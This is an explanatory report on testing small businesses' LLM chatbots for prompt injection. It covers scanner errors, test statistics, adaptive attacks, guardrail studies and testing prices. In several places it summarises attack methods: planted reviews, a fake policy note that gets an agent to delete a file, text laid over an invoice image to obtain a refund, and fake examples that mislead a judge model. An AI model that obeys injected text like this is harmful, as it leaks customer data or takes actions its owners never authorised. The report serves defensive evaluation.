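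An evaluator that searches for refusal phrases could easily misjudge a shop's chatbot. If someone asks a boot shop's chatbot for a computer program and it replies "Let's get back to boots!", it has declined the request, as the owner wants. But the reply contains no standard refusal phrase, so the evaluator may count the attack as a success.

### Thirty-one alarms, six of them real

Suppose the shoe shop runs 500 attacks and 10 of them really succeed. The evaluator misses 37% of the successes, taking the worst result from 2024, and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, which is an assumption. The number of successes in the report is then

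$$0.63 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 490 = 6.3 + 24.5 \approx 31.$$

About 25 of the 31 reported problems are false. The report gives an attack success rate of about 6% when the true rate is 2%, and it misses about four of the ten real problems.

False alarms outnumber correct flags because failed attacks are much more common than successful ones. With 490 failed attacks and 10 successful ones, even a small error rate on the failures produces more than 10 false alarms. The table keeps the error rates constant and varies the number of successful attacks.

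| Real successes in 500 attacks | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total in the report | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 25 | 31 | 80% |
| 50 | 32 | 23 | 54 | 42% |
| 200 | 126 | 15 | 141 | 11% |

A scan is therefore most reliable when the chatbot is very insecure. It is bad at distinguishing a sound chatbot from one with a few serious flaws, because the difference between 25 flags and 31 could be due to chance. If false flags occur at random, their number would vary by about five from one set of attacks to the next.

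The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% seems plausible, since OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 4.5% of failed attacks in the independent comparison, and the search for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 2.7%. An evaluator with high overall accuracy can have a higher false-alarm rate. One that is right 89% of the time makes 55 mistakes in 500 replies. If only 10 attacks succeeded, at most 10 of those mistakes can be misses, so at least 45 must be false alarms, or about 9% of the 490 failed attacks. The 89% may not carry over to a shop's chatbot, where successes may be rarer and the attacks different.

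### Who reads the report?

A tester would open the 31 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. At three minutes each, that would take the owner about an hour and a half, which is worth £39 at £25 an hour. This is affordable, but it assumes the owner can tell a made-up order number from a real one and knows what the chatbot was supposed to say.

Finding the successful attacks that the scanner missed takes much longer because they are among the other 469 replies. At one minute each, reading them all would take nearly eight hours and cost £195, more than twice the shop's expected annual loss of £86 under the earlier assumptions. Few owners would do this, which seems reasonable.

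If nobody reviews the results, the owner has to trust all 31 or ignore them. Trusting them could mean paying a web designer to fix 25 problems that don't exist, or sending the whole list to the plugin's supplier. The supplier's support staff will probably open the first few, see that they are harmless and close the ticket, even though the real leak may be number 19. Ignoring the report wastes only the afternoon, unless the owner also decides that the chatbot must be fine because the alarms looked silly.

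Stricter standards for scanners would help. Brokman and colleagues proposed that a scanner should not qualify for detecting a type of vulnerability if its evaluator's accuracy for that type falls below a set threshold, even if the scanner includes the relevant attacks. Until somebody enforces such a rule, running a second evaluator on the same replies is a cheap substitute for someone with the technical skill to check the first evaluator's accuracy. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 attacks that really succeeded, so a person could have found most of the successful attacks by reading about a tenth of the replies.

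### The case for using one anyway

Despite these errors, scanners are useful. A free scanner can send a chatbot 500 attacks, which few people would type by hand, and the business pays only for the model's replies. An owner with little expertise can confirm some of the findings by reading the saved replies, such as when the chatbot has printed its entire system prompt or written a working computer program. The weakest chatbots are also the ones for which most alarms are real.

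The strongest argument for using a scanner is that it can repeat a test exactly. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* describes how developers compare a new model version or configuration with the old one before release. The shoe shop could do the same when it changes its system prompt or when the supplier switches models. It should save the list of attacks and reuse it, because a new list from an attacker model would make the two scans hard to compare.

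Some evaluator errors cancel out when scans from before and after a change are compared. If about 25 flags are false in both scans, a rise from 31 flags to 141 still shows something has gone wrong. Erez and colleagues found that evaluator uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar across their three models, which supports comparing scans this way.

A new model may phrase its refusals differently, which also changes the number of false alarms. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, human labels gave the two Llama models similar attack success rates, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier rated the older model more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation rated it less vulnerable, at 3.5% against 7.7%. If a shop had chosen its model using either tool, the choice would have mostly reflected how that tool scores responses.

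Comparing the results of individual attacks is safer than comparing totals. If 480 of the 500 verdicts stay the same after an update, someone can read the other 20 pairs of replies in less than an hour. This won't find a flaw the evaluator missed both times, but it is a practical way to notice that an update has made something worse.

A supplier is in the best position to use a scanner like this. It can scan a copy of its own chatbot with the tool logs open, have a programmer check which alarms are real, and fix those flaws. A small firm that built its own application can do much the same if it sets aside time to read the results. An owner who has a hosted chatbot and no technical help would probably learn more from trying a dozen attacks on the shop's own rules and reading every reply. That owner could also ask the supplier for its latest scan results and what its staff found when they checked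 the alarms.

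## How much does a passed test prove?

Suppose the owner tries ten attacks on the chatbot, reads every reply and finds nothing wrong. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, $p$, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest success rate still compatible with a clean result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

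where the approximation works well for more than about 30 attempts. For ten attempts the exact formula gives 26%, so a chatbot that gives in to a quarter of attacks could pass with a bit of luck. The last column of the table supposes that the true rate is this high and that an attacker then makes 300 attempts.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | True success rate could be up to | Chance of at least one success in 300 further attempts |
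|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |

The tester needs many more attempts than the attacker, who has to succeed only once. To be confident that an attacker making 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the owner would need about 17,500 test attempts without a success. The calculation also assumes that the owner has recognised every success, but scanners often miss some.

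### Why real attempts are not independent

A model's replies are partly random, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A tester who tries each attack once will therefore miss some that work.

Attackers also learn from their failures. OpenAI tested the same attacker model with separate attempts and with access to the results of its earlier attempts. Given the same number of attempts, the model broke more test cases when it could see its earlier results, and the difference was larger when it had many attempts.

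In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show that a defence can survive a short test but break in a longer one. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and built an attacker that sends ten messages per round, then rewrites the most successful ones for the next round. Five of the defences they tested relied on a model to recognise or refuse attacks. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, some of these five had leaked fragments or even part of the secrets, but none had broken completely. The first broke in round 39 and the last in round 277. The attacker made almost no progress for long stretches before one message extracted nearly everything.

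The simple formula isn't badly wrong here. With no complete break in 250 attempts, it puts the break rate at no more than 1.2%, and one break in a few hundred or a few thousand messages is well below that. But 250 failed attempts don't prove that the defence holds.

A harder problem is that the tester chooses the attacks. The formula covers further attacks drawn from the same source as the ones in the test, but not attacks based on a different idea, however many attempts the tester makes.

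### A perfect score on 250 attacks

This matters for one of the few tests involving a small or medium-sized business. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets a shop upload its documents and set up a chatbot without programming. The researchers, from RMIT University, tried it with an online retailer, All Table Sports Australia.

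The service has two defences. Guard instructions in the system prompt tell the model to politely refuse any customer message it judges to be an attack. A separate detector, GenTel-Shield, checks the input first and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Xie and colleagues tested both defences on two OpenAI models and one small Mistral model, using 250 ordinary queries from the retailer's records and 250 attacks.

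| Defence | Attacks caught, of 250 | Share caught | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3, depending on the model | 0.4–1.2% | 0 |
| Guard instructions | 249 or 250 | 99.6–100% | 0 |
| Detector | 204 | 81.6% | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 100% | 1 |

The low number of false alarms is a good result, because the ordinary queries came from real customers and a filter that turns customers away is useless to a shop. The scores on attacks are less convincing. Xie and colleagues refined the guard instructions by testing them repeatedly against known injection patterns, and the final version mentions specific tricks, such as a fake "SYSTEM PATCH" or a demand to end the reply with a set line. The 250 test attacks probably use similar tricks, so the scores may overstate how well the guard would handle unfamiliar ones.

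The attacks came from the same research project as the detector and were adapted to suit a shop. That should have favoured the detector, yet it missed 46 of them. Nobody tried to write a new attack after seeing the defences. As printed, the guard instructions cover only what the user types, not reviews or other retrieved text.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge part of this, warning that the near-perfect scores depend on careful tuning for one scenario and may not carry over to new domains or attacks. They consider the detector easier to reuse, despite its lower score.

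### Catching an attack and preventing harm

The scores measure how many inputs the system flagged, not what the chatbot would have done with the rest. The figures in the first row therefore can't establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the models' own safety training is largely ineffective against prompt injection. A model that ignores an injected command and answers the question about delivery times has resisted the attack, but it counts as a miss because it didn't flag the input.

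Such quiet resistance may be common, because OpenAI's models almost never misused the Slack tool for an ordinary visitor in the plugin experiments. Attacks on Xie's undefended chatbot therefore probably succeeded much less than 99% of the time, and the defences probably helped less than that figure suggests.

A high detection rate can also hide serious harm. A defence may catch 249 of 250 attacks, but the one it misses could get the chatbot to send out a customer's address. To measure harm, a tester would have to run the missed attacks against a working copy of the shop. With guard instructions alone, the model that decides whether there is an attack is the same model the attacker is trying to mislead.

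### Attacks written to beat the defence

Xie's attacks were static, meaning they came from a fixed list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises it in response to the defence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for retrieval, describes as standard the view that testing a defence only on attacks older than itself "establishes nothing". This seems a little harsh for a shop, where a prankster may well paste in a prompt from the internet and stopping that is worth something, but it is a fair warning about more determined attackers.

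The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four methods. One adjusts the attack using the model's internal calculations, one trains an attacker model by trial and error, and one has a language model keep rewriting the most promising attacks. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 people. All four repeat a cycle of trying attacks, scoring them and revising the best. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

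Two of the broken defences rely on prompt wording, as Xie's guard instructions do. One of them, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Xie and colleagues drew on it for their design. Static attacks beat these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Of four detectors, three failed against over 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth against 71%. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

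Detectors struggle with attacks that resemble ordinary office notes. One successful attack was a short note claiming that, under a new company policy, staff must delete a certain temporary file whenever they reschedule a meeting. It contained no order to ignore earlier instructions, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block many ordinary notes.

### How large is the gap?

Later studies confirm that adaptive attacks do better than static ones, but the size of the difference varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares both kinds of attack on the same defences and finds a smaller average difference, at least with two small open models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences more than half the time.

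The newest results come from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 AI agents worked together on each attack and shared notes about what worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model call an unrelated tool. When the agents ran on older Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. When they ran on Argon itself, they succeeded against it in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

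| Target | Success of weaker attacks | Success of stronger attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defences based on prompt wording | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Several defences on one small open model, on average | 21.7% | 41.8% | *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* |
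| Gemini 4 Argon, within 150 attempts | About 0% | 13% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The rows aren't comparable, because the tasks, models and numbers of attempts differ. The adaptive rates also don't measure the chance that a single message works. In the Gemini row, for example, a scenario counts as broken if any of 150 attempts succeeds.

Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and gave their search the detectors' confidence scores, which a shop's chat window doesn't show. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate defences. They also chose mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so a model that would refuse a plainly malicious action could still fail. In a smaller trial with those defences on and a different attacker, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That trial tested Gemini 3.6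 Flash, an older and weaker model than Argon.

The success of an attack also depends heavily on the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports tests of automated attacks on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The best single-task method succeeded 45% of the time against a small open model and about 5% against GPT-5. The figure for GPT-5 rose to 30% when a combination counted as broken if any of four independent attempts worked. Attacks developed on the small models did not carry over to GPT-5.

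### How defenders have replied

Developers of defences have mostly accepted the criticism. The revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) still reports a 1.9% attack success rate on a common static test, but states that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Others now attack their own work before publishing. For *MINE* (2026), the developers designed an attack using full knowledge of their filter, and it succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. That result is more useful than a score against old attacks, though someone else might think of a better attack.

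Even a serious attempt to break a defence can fail without showing that the defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with a published attack program, but in most configurations the program never achieved even a partial success that it could learn from. The paper left this out of its results rather than reporting it as a perfect score, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

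OpenAI has trained an automated attacker and its defending models against each other. Its GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the collection of human-written attacks from Dziemian's competition, except one that OpenAI judged to be a grading error. When the automated attacker wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% worked. The progress seems real, but OpenAI still describes robustness as "far from solved".

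### Would anyone go to this trouble for a shop?

A fraudster who wants a small discount from a shop is unlikely to run 16 AI agents to get it. Khodayari and colleagues found mostly crude, repeated templates on the open web, which also suggests that most attackers don't adapt their attacks. A test against known attacks may therefore cover a good part of what a single shop with an unusual chatbot will face.

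The calculation is different for a plugin that thousands of shops use, because one successful attack could work on many of them. An attacker can also practise elsewhere before attacking the real system. OpenAI demonstrated this in its own office, on an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs. Its automated attacker tried many messages in a simulation. It then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

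Anyone can install a free WordPress plugin on a private site and practice the same way there. The shop's own transcripts would then show only the finished attack, without the hundreds of failed attempts that might have warned the owner.

Attackers can also reuse attacks that others developed against different models. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant ones. A small business that saves money by using a cheaper model may therefore be open to attacks developed for a much more valuable target.

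### Claims that a test can support

A test can prove that a flaw exists with a single successful attack. If the chatbot prints another customer's address, and the address matches a record in the database, the tester has found a leak, even if every other attack failed or the list of attacks was poor.

A test can also show that a repair stops a particular attack, if the tester repeats the attack enough times. The number of repeats needed depends on how often the attack worked before the repair. The table gives the number of failed attempts in a row that would happen less than 5% of the time if the repair had changed nothing.

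| How often the attack worked before the repair | Failures in a row needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 5 |
| 1 time in 4 | 11 |
| 1 time in 11 | 32 |
| 1 time in 100 | 299 |

The third row matches the attack that copied the NotLikeAI developer's system prompts. If he had changed his prompt and then seen the attack fail five times, he would have learned almost nothing. Even 32 failures would be evidence only about that attack. If the repair is a filter for one phrase, an attacker can get around it by rewording the phrase, so the tester should also try several variations.

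The strongest claim is that the application cannot carry out a certain action at all. To test this in the shoe shop, a programmer can skip the model and send the lookup code a request for order 4418 with the wrong email address. If the code rejects it, it will also reject an identical request from the model. A few well-chosen requests sent this way, such as one with a blank email address, can establish more than thousands of chat messages.

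Deep and colleagues offer some support for relying on ordinary code. Their only successful defence was a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Alone or combined with the other defences, it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, this result follows partly from the method, because the scoring program also looked for the exact text of the secrets. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter could have let it through and the scoring program would not have counted it. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which the paper recommends for checking such safeguards.

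Restrictions on tools can also have weak points, especially if a language model helps set them. Progent is a program that limits which tool calls an AI agent may make, and it can use a language model to update those limits during a task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that Progent's developers attacked this updating step and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. A fixed rule that an owner sets by hand is less flexible, but an attacker can't change it by manipulating a model. It still permits misuse within the rule. For example, an attacker could persuade a chatbot that may issue refunds of up to £20 to issue many of them, unless the code also limits their number.

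### When old results stop applying

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and content that was tested. When the supplier switches to a new model, the old attack success rates no longer apply, even if the business hasn't changed any settings. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two generations of Google's model, and the success rate fell from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Just turning off Kimi K2's step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate from 30% to 35%.

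Model providers train on attacks like those in public collections, so new models usually resist known attacks better, and a saved list of attacks gradually finds fewer problems. Rerunning the list can still reveal that an update has made something worse, but a pass is only weak evidence that the application will resist new attacks.

Changes to the system prompt can also make old test results unreliable. An owner who deletes the ban on programming while tidying up the instructions, for example, could remove the protection it gave. Adding a tool makes old results incomplete. If the shoe shop's chatbot could not issue refunds when the owner tested it, no attack on the list could have produced one, so the results don't show whether an attack could do so once the chatbot has a refund tool.

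A test result can become outdated even if the application doesn't change. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Argon's resistance fell only because the attacker had a better model. The shop can't predict such a change and would find no sign of it in its own records.

The result of the direct check on the lookup code stays valid longer, because neither a new chatbot model nor a cleverer attacker changes how the code compares the two email addresses. The programmer needs to repeat the check when somebody edits that code, or when the supplier adds another tool that can read the same orders.

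## What outside help can a small business buy or get from public bodies?

If the owner of the shoe shop does not know a programmer who can send requests straight to the lookup code, he can hire a security firm to do that and to attack the chatbot by hand. He could also buy a filter that tries to block attacks, or look for free help from a public body. Most sellers target larger customers, though, and most of the free help has little to do with chatbots.

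### A penetration test from start to finish

Security firms describe their tests of LLM applications in similar terms. At the shoe shop, a test would go roughly like this:

1. The tester and the owner agree on what to attack. Accorian's *AI Chatbot Penetration Testing* begins by mapping the chat window, the model provider, the databases and any outside services. If a supplier hosts the chatbot, it has to give permission too.
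2. The tester talks to the chatbot as a customer would, watches what the browser sends, and lists every way that text can reach the model, including the reviews.
3. The tester attacks by hand, for example by planting a review on a copy of the site or asking for other people's orders, and revises each attempt in light of the reply.
4. The tester writes a report. FlowHunt's *AI Chatbot Penetration Testing* promises a summary for non-technical readers, a severity rating for each flaw, the exact attack that exposed it, and suggested repairs with an estimate of the effort.
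5. After the repairs, the tester repeats the successful attacks. FlowHunt includes this in the price if it happens within 30 days of the report.

The third step would probably reveal the flaw that let visitors forge conversations with chatbot plugins, because web testers routinely alter what a browser sends.

Accorian lists garak and Giskard, two of the free scanners, among its tools, so the buyer is paying mostly for someone who can tell a real leak from a false alarm and follow it up. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* is mainly manual and recommends fixes for the underlying cause of each flaw. For the shoe shop, that would mean making the code check who is asking for an order instead of adding another forbidden phrase to the system prompt.

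Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives examples from the firm's own work, which included over 100 assessments with generative AI in 2025. One retailer's application read photographs of customers' invoices and approved refunds. When Kroll's testers laid text over the picture of an invoice, the application approved the refund immediately instead of passing it to a person. At an online pharmacy, the testers got past the filter in front of a chatbot and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. Kroll writes that its tests "frequently" found prompt injection but gives no rate, and firms that pay for such tests are not typical small businesses.

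In a two-day paid test, the tester may spend one day writing the report. That leaves little time for attacks, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the application is secure.

### Published prices

Many testing firms publish no prices. Accorian, for example, quotes only on request. The best public evidence of what testers charge comes from G-Cloud, the UK government's catalogue of cloud and security services. YesWeHack, a security company listed there, says the catalogue is open to public bodies and charities. A shop couldn't order from it but could use its prices as a guide.

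Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) lists separate day rates for AI red teaming and ordinary web testing. Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2026), a rate card from an unnamed supplier, also lists both. Digital Marketplace's *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026), from the IT company Six Degrees, lists only ordinary tests. The last two columns of the table show the day rate multiplied by the number of days, using the AI rate where there is one and the ordinary rate otherwise.

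| Supplier | AI test, per day | Ordinary web test, per day | Two days | Four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razorthorn Security | £1,000–1,350 | £900–1,150 | £2,000–2,700 | £4,000–5,400 |
| Unnamed G-Cloud supplier | £1,600 | £1,200 | £3,200 | £6,400 |
| Six Degrees | None listed | £1,100–1,200 | £2,200–2,400 | £4,400–4,800 |
| FlowHunt (not on G-Cloud) | €2,400 | None listed | €4,800 | €9,600 |

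Both British suppliers that list AI testing and ordinary testing charge more for AI testing. The unnamed supplier charges a third more. Its price card from two years earlier, Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2024), listed no AI testing and priced an ordinary test at £1,000 a day. Razorthorn's prices have risen more slowly. Its listing in the previous edition of the catalogue, Razorthorn Security's *AI Red Teaming*, gave prices of £950 to £1,250 a day.

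To estimate the price of a test, a buyer needs the number of days as well as the day rate. Six Degrees allows one day for every 15 interactive pages of a website and at least one more for the report, so even a very small test takes two days. FlowHunt also charges for at least two days, which covers a simple chatbot with no outside tools. A chatbot with retrieval and up to three tools takes three or four days, and an autonomous agent takes five or more. The shoe shop would fall in the middle group because of its order lookup. FlowHunt also sells its own chatbot platform, so it knows the technology well but may be testing a competitor's product.

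American prices for ordinary application tests vary even more. Three suppliers quoted the state of Mississippi for "Application Penetration Testing (Per Application)": $1,750 in Global Solutions Group's *RFP 4350* (2024), $8,000 in Shorebreak's *RFP 4350* (2024) and $21,200 in CDWG's *RFP 4350* (2024). The suppliers almost certainly had different amounts of work in mind. An owner who receives a very low quote should ask how many hours a person will spend on the chatbot, because some of that price may buy only an automatic scan. Blaze Infosec, which sells such tests, writes that $5,000 to $10,000 generally pays for a few days of manual work on one target.

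### Can a small firm afford one?

Official statistics don't show what small firms spend on security, so this comparison assumes that a firm spends 3% of its turnover on IT and a tenth of that on security. The shoe shop, with four staff and a turnover of £400,000, would have £1,200 a year for security. A company with 30 staff and a turnover of £3 million would have £9,000.

A three-day test at £1,600 a day costs £4,800 before VAT, which is four years of the shop's security budget and just over half of the larger company's budget for one year. At Razorthorn's lowest rate, the same test costs £3,000, or two and a half years of the shop's budget. Either way, the shop would have nothing left for backups or for fixing the problems the tester finds.

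The test is even worse value when compared with the shop's likely losses, so the shop shouldn't buy it. Under the earlier assumptions, the expected loss from the chatbot was £86 a year, so the £4,800 test costs as much as about 56 years of losses. Even if the true figure is ten times as high, the test would have to prevent every loss for more than five years to pay for itself, and its results would be out of date long before then.

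The larger company might reasonably buy a test if it built its own application and lets it issue refunds or read customer records. A supplier has a stronger case because it can fix what the tester finds and spread the cost across its customers. For a plugin with 1,000 paying customers, £4,800 comes to £4.80 each.

### Testing by subscription

Some companies sell testing as a subscription instead of a single job. In a January 2026 price list from Freeit (2026), a year of testing by the security company Synack costs $186,000 for one web application. That price is for the edition approved for US government use, so an ordinary company may pay less, but even a tenth of it would be far too much for most small businesses. The service, which isn't specific to LLMs, combines automatic scans with a continuous search for flaws and includes two checklists based on recognised standards.

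Anyone who buys such a service also needs someone to receive the findings throughout the year and arrange the fixes. A firm with its own developers can do that, unlike a florist with a hosted chatbot.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a filter that tries to block malicious input or harmful output while the application runs. It doesn't show the owner what an attacker could do. It sits between the chat window and the model, so only someone who controls the code there, usually the supplier, can install it. A shop with a hosted chatbot can ask whether the supplier uses a guardrail but normally can't add its own.

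Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found 13 guardrail products on the market in the summer of 2024, nine commercial and four open source. Only four of the commercial products came with a trial, and several had little technical documentation. The researchers tested seven products with 500 prompts, about three-quarters of them attacks. The prompts imitated messages to a translation assistant, a banking chatbot, a database tool and a general chatbot.

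Gakh and Bahsi (2025) studied three of the open-source products in more depth in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*. They built a chatbot that answers questions about documents, wrote 11,000 attacks that made it reveal its system prompt, and added 1,000 ordinary messages. In the table, a false alarm is a harmless message that the guardrail flagged.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught (Palit and Woods) | False alarms (Palit and Woods) | Attacks caught (Gakh and Bahsi) | False alarms (Gakh and Bahsi) |
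|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 60% | 12% | 99.9% | 13% |
| Rebuff | 84% | 68% | 98% | 3% |
| Vigil | 52% | 9% | 84% | 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% | 7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5, asked to spot attacks | 94% | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-3.5 is in the table for comparison and isn't a guardrail product. The seventh product, LangKit, has two checks, and each caught less than a quarter of the attacks.

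The same product did much better in the second study, partly because the attacks were less varied. All of them tried to extract the system prompt, using combinations of five techniques. Gakh and Bahsi also chose several detection thresholds after seeing results on the same messages used for scoring, which inflates the scores.

They also repaired Rebuff before scoring it. Rebuff uses a language model to judge each message. This check wrongly flagged about half of the ordinary messages with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only 2% with GPT-4o. The researchers in the first study used GPT-3.5, which probably explains much of Rebuff's 68% false-alarm rate there.

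Another of Rebuff's checks puts a random "canary word" in the system prompt and raises an alarm if the word appears in a reply. As supplied, it missed nearly every leak, and a similar check in Vigil missed all of them. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the model when to include the word, Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94% of the attacks, depending on the type. An owner who had installed either product without testing it could have taken the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was leaking.

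The model that judges messages is itself open to prompt injection. Gakh and Bahsi added text to an attack so that it looked like one of the judge's worked examples, followed by a new, harmless message. The judge scored the harmless message instead and let the attack through, even when the judge was GPT-4o.

### What a guardrail would do to a shop's customers

Attacks made up most of the messages in both studies, but nearly all of a real shop's messages come from ordinary customers. When Palit and Woods attached the system prompt to each message, Lakera Guard caught 71% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages. At those rates, if the shoe shop received 1,000 genuine messages and 10 attacks in a month, it would stop about 7 attacks and turn away 140 genuine messages.

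On an older public collection of prompts, Lakera Guard caught the same share of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless messages. At that rate, the shop would turn away 7 genuine messages instead of 140. The true number is probably between the two, because some of the harmless prompts in the first test were written to resemble attacks, and the developers may have trained Lakera Guard on the public collection.

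A filter can also be too slow. Lakera Guard took less than a tenth of a second per message in the main test, but Rebuff took 29 seconds, and few customers would wait that long for an answer to a routine question. When the researchers attached the system prompts, Rebuff took minutes and they gave up on it.

Palit and Woods write that GPT-3.5 missed every handmade attack once it had the system prompt. This finding needs correcting because it contradicts their overall figures, in which GPT-3.5 caught 99% of all the attacks in that test. Its real problem was that it also flagged 86% of the harmless messages.

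Both studies used product versions that are now old, and some of the products have surely improved. But the detection rates in both results tables come from attacks not adapted to the filters, and Nasr and colleagues found that detectors do much worse against adaptive attacks. A guardrail can stop people who paste in old prompts, but it doesn't replace a limit in the code on the refunds a chatbot can issue.

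### Who owns these products now

Larger security companies have since bought several of the businesses behind the 13 products, according to the buyers' announcements.

| Business | Buyer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI (LLM Guard and Rebuff) | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 |
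| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 |

Small users of Promptfoo's free scanner have kept access since OpenAI announced that it was buying the company.

It is less clear what happened to the others' small customers. The buyers mostly presented the purchases as additions to security platforms they sell to large organisations. They may have kept the smaller plans, but a customer who wants one filter for one chatbot is not an obvious priority for them. A small supplier should check whether it can still buy the filter separately, and for how long, before building it into a product.

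Open-source products such as LLM Guard have an advantage because anyone with a copy of the code can keep using it, but somebody still has to maintain it. Palit and Woods found outdated instructions and code in the open-source products even before these purchases.

### Help from public bodies

Government guidance on AI security is free, and some of it is good, but it is only advice. Australia's cyber security agency publishes AI guidance for small businesses that an owner can follow without a technical background. The UK government's voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) is mainly for organisations that build or run AI systems and includes testing among its principles, so it is more useful to a plugin supplier than to a shop.

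In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a long guide to the risks of generative AI. TrustedSec bases its paid tests partly on this guide, which suggests that it is written for security professionals. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, published a 12-step security guide for small businesses in 2021. It was written before shops had LLM chatbots, but its advice on passwords and backups is still sound.

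Singapore's government published a draft *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications* in 2025. It explains how to test a whole application instead of just the model, and covers false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to malicious prompts. A free toolkit called Moonshot can run many of the tests. The user still has to connect it to the chatbot and interpret the results, so the kit suits a small software company better than a business without technical staff.

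Free public vulnerability checks test a firm's systems but not its chatbot. The NCSC's *Check Your Cyber Security* looks for common weaknesses in a firm's website, email and internet connection. The American agency CISA scans the internet-facing systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure for known flaws. Neither check sends prompts to the chatbot, so a firm's website could pass while its chatbot disclosed customers' addresses. The checks are still worth using where a firm qualifies, since most attacks on small firms don't involve prompt injection.

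University security clinics and the EU's European Digital Innovation Hubs are two other kinds of public help that could include a real test of a chatbot. In the clinics, most of which are in the United States, students help small organisations for free under their teachers' supervision. They usually work on basic security, but a clinic with a suitable student could spend an afternoon attacking a chatbot. The hubs let small firms try out technology before investing in it, often free or at a reduced price. The help a firm gets from either depends on the local staff and how many others are waiting.

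| Kind of help | Does it test an LLM application? | Cost to the business | What the business needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Yes, by hand and usually with scanners | About £2,000–6,400 for two to four days at the British day rates | Permission from the supplier, and someone to make the repairs |
| Testing subscription | Possibly, if the contract includes it | $186,000 a year in the one public price | Staff to deal with findings all year |
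| Guardrail | No, it filters messages | Nothing for open-source code apart from running costs; often no public price otherwise | Control of the application's code, and time to check for false alarms |
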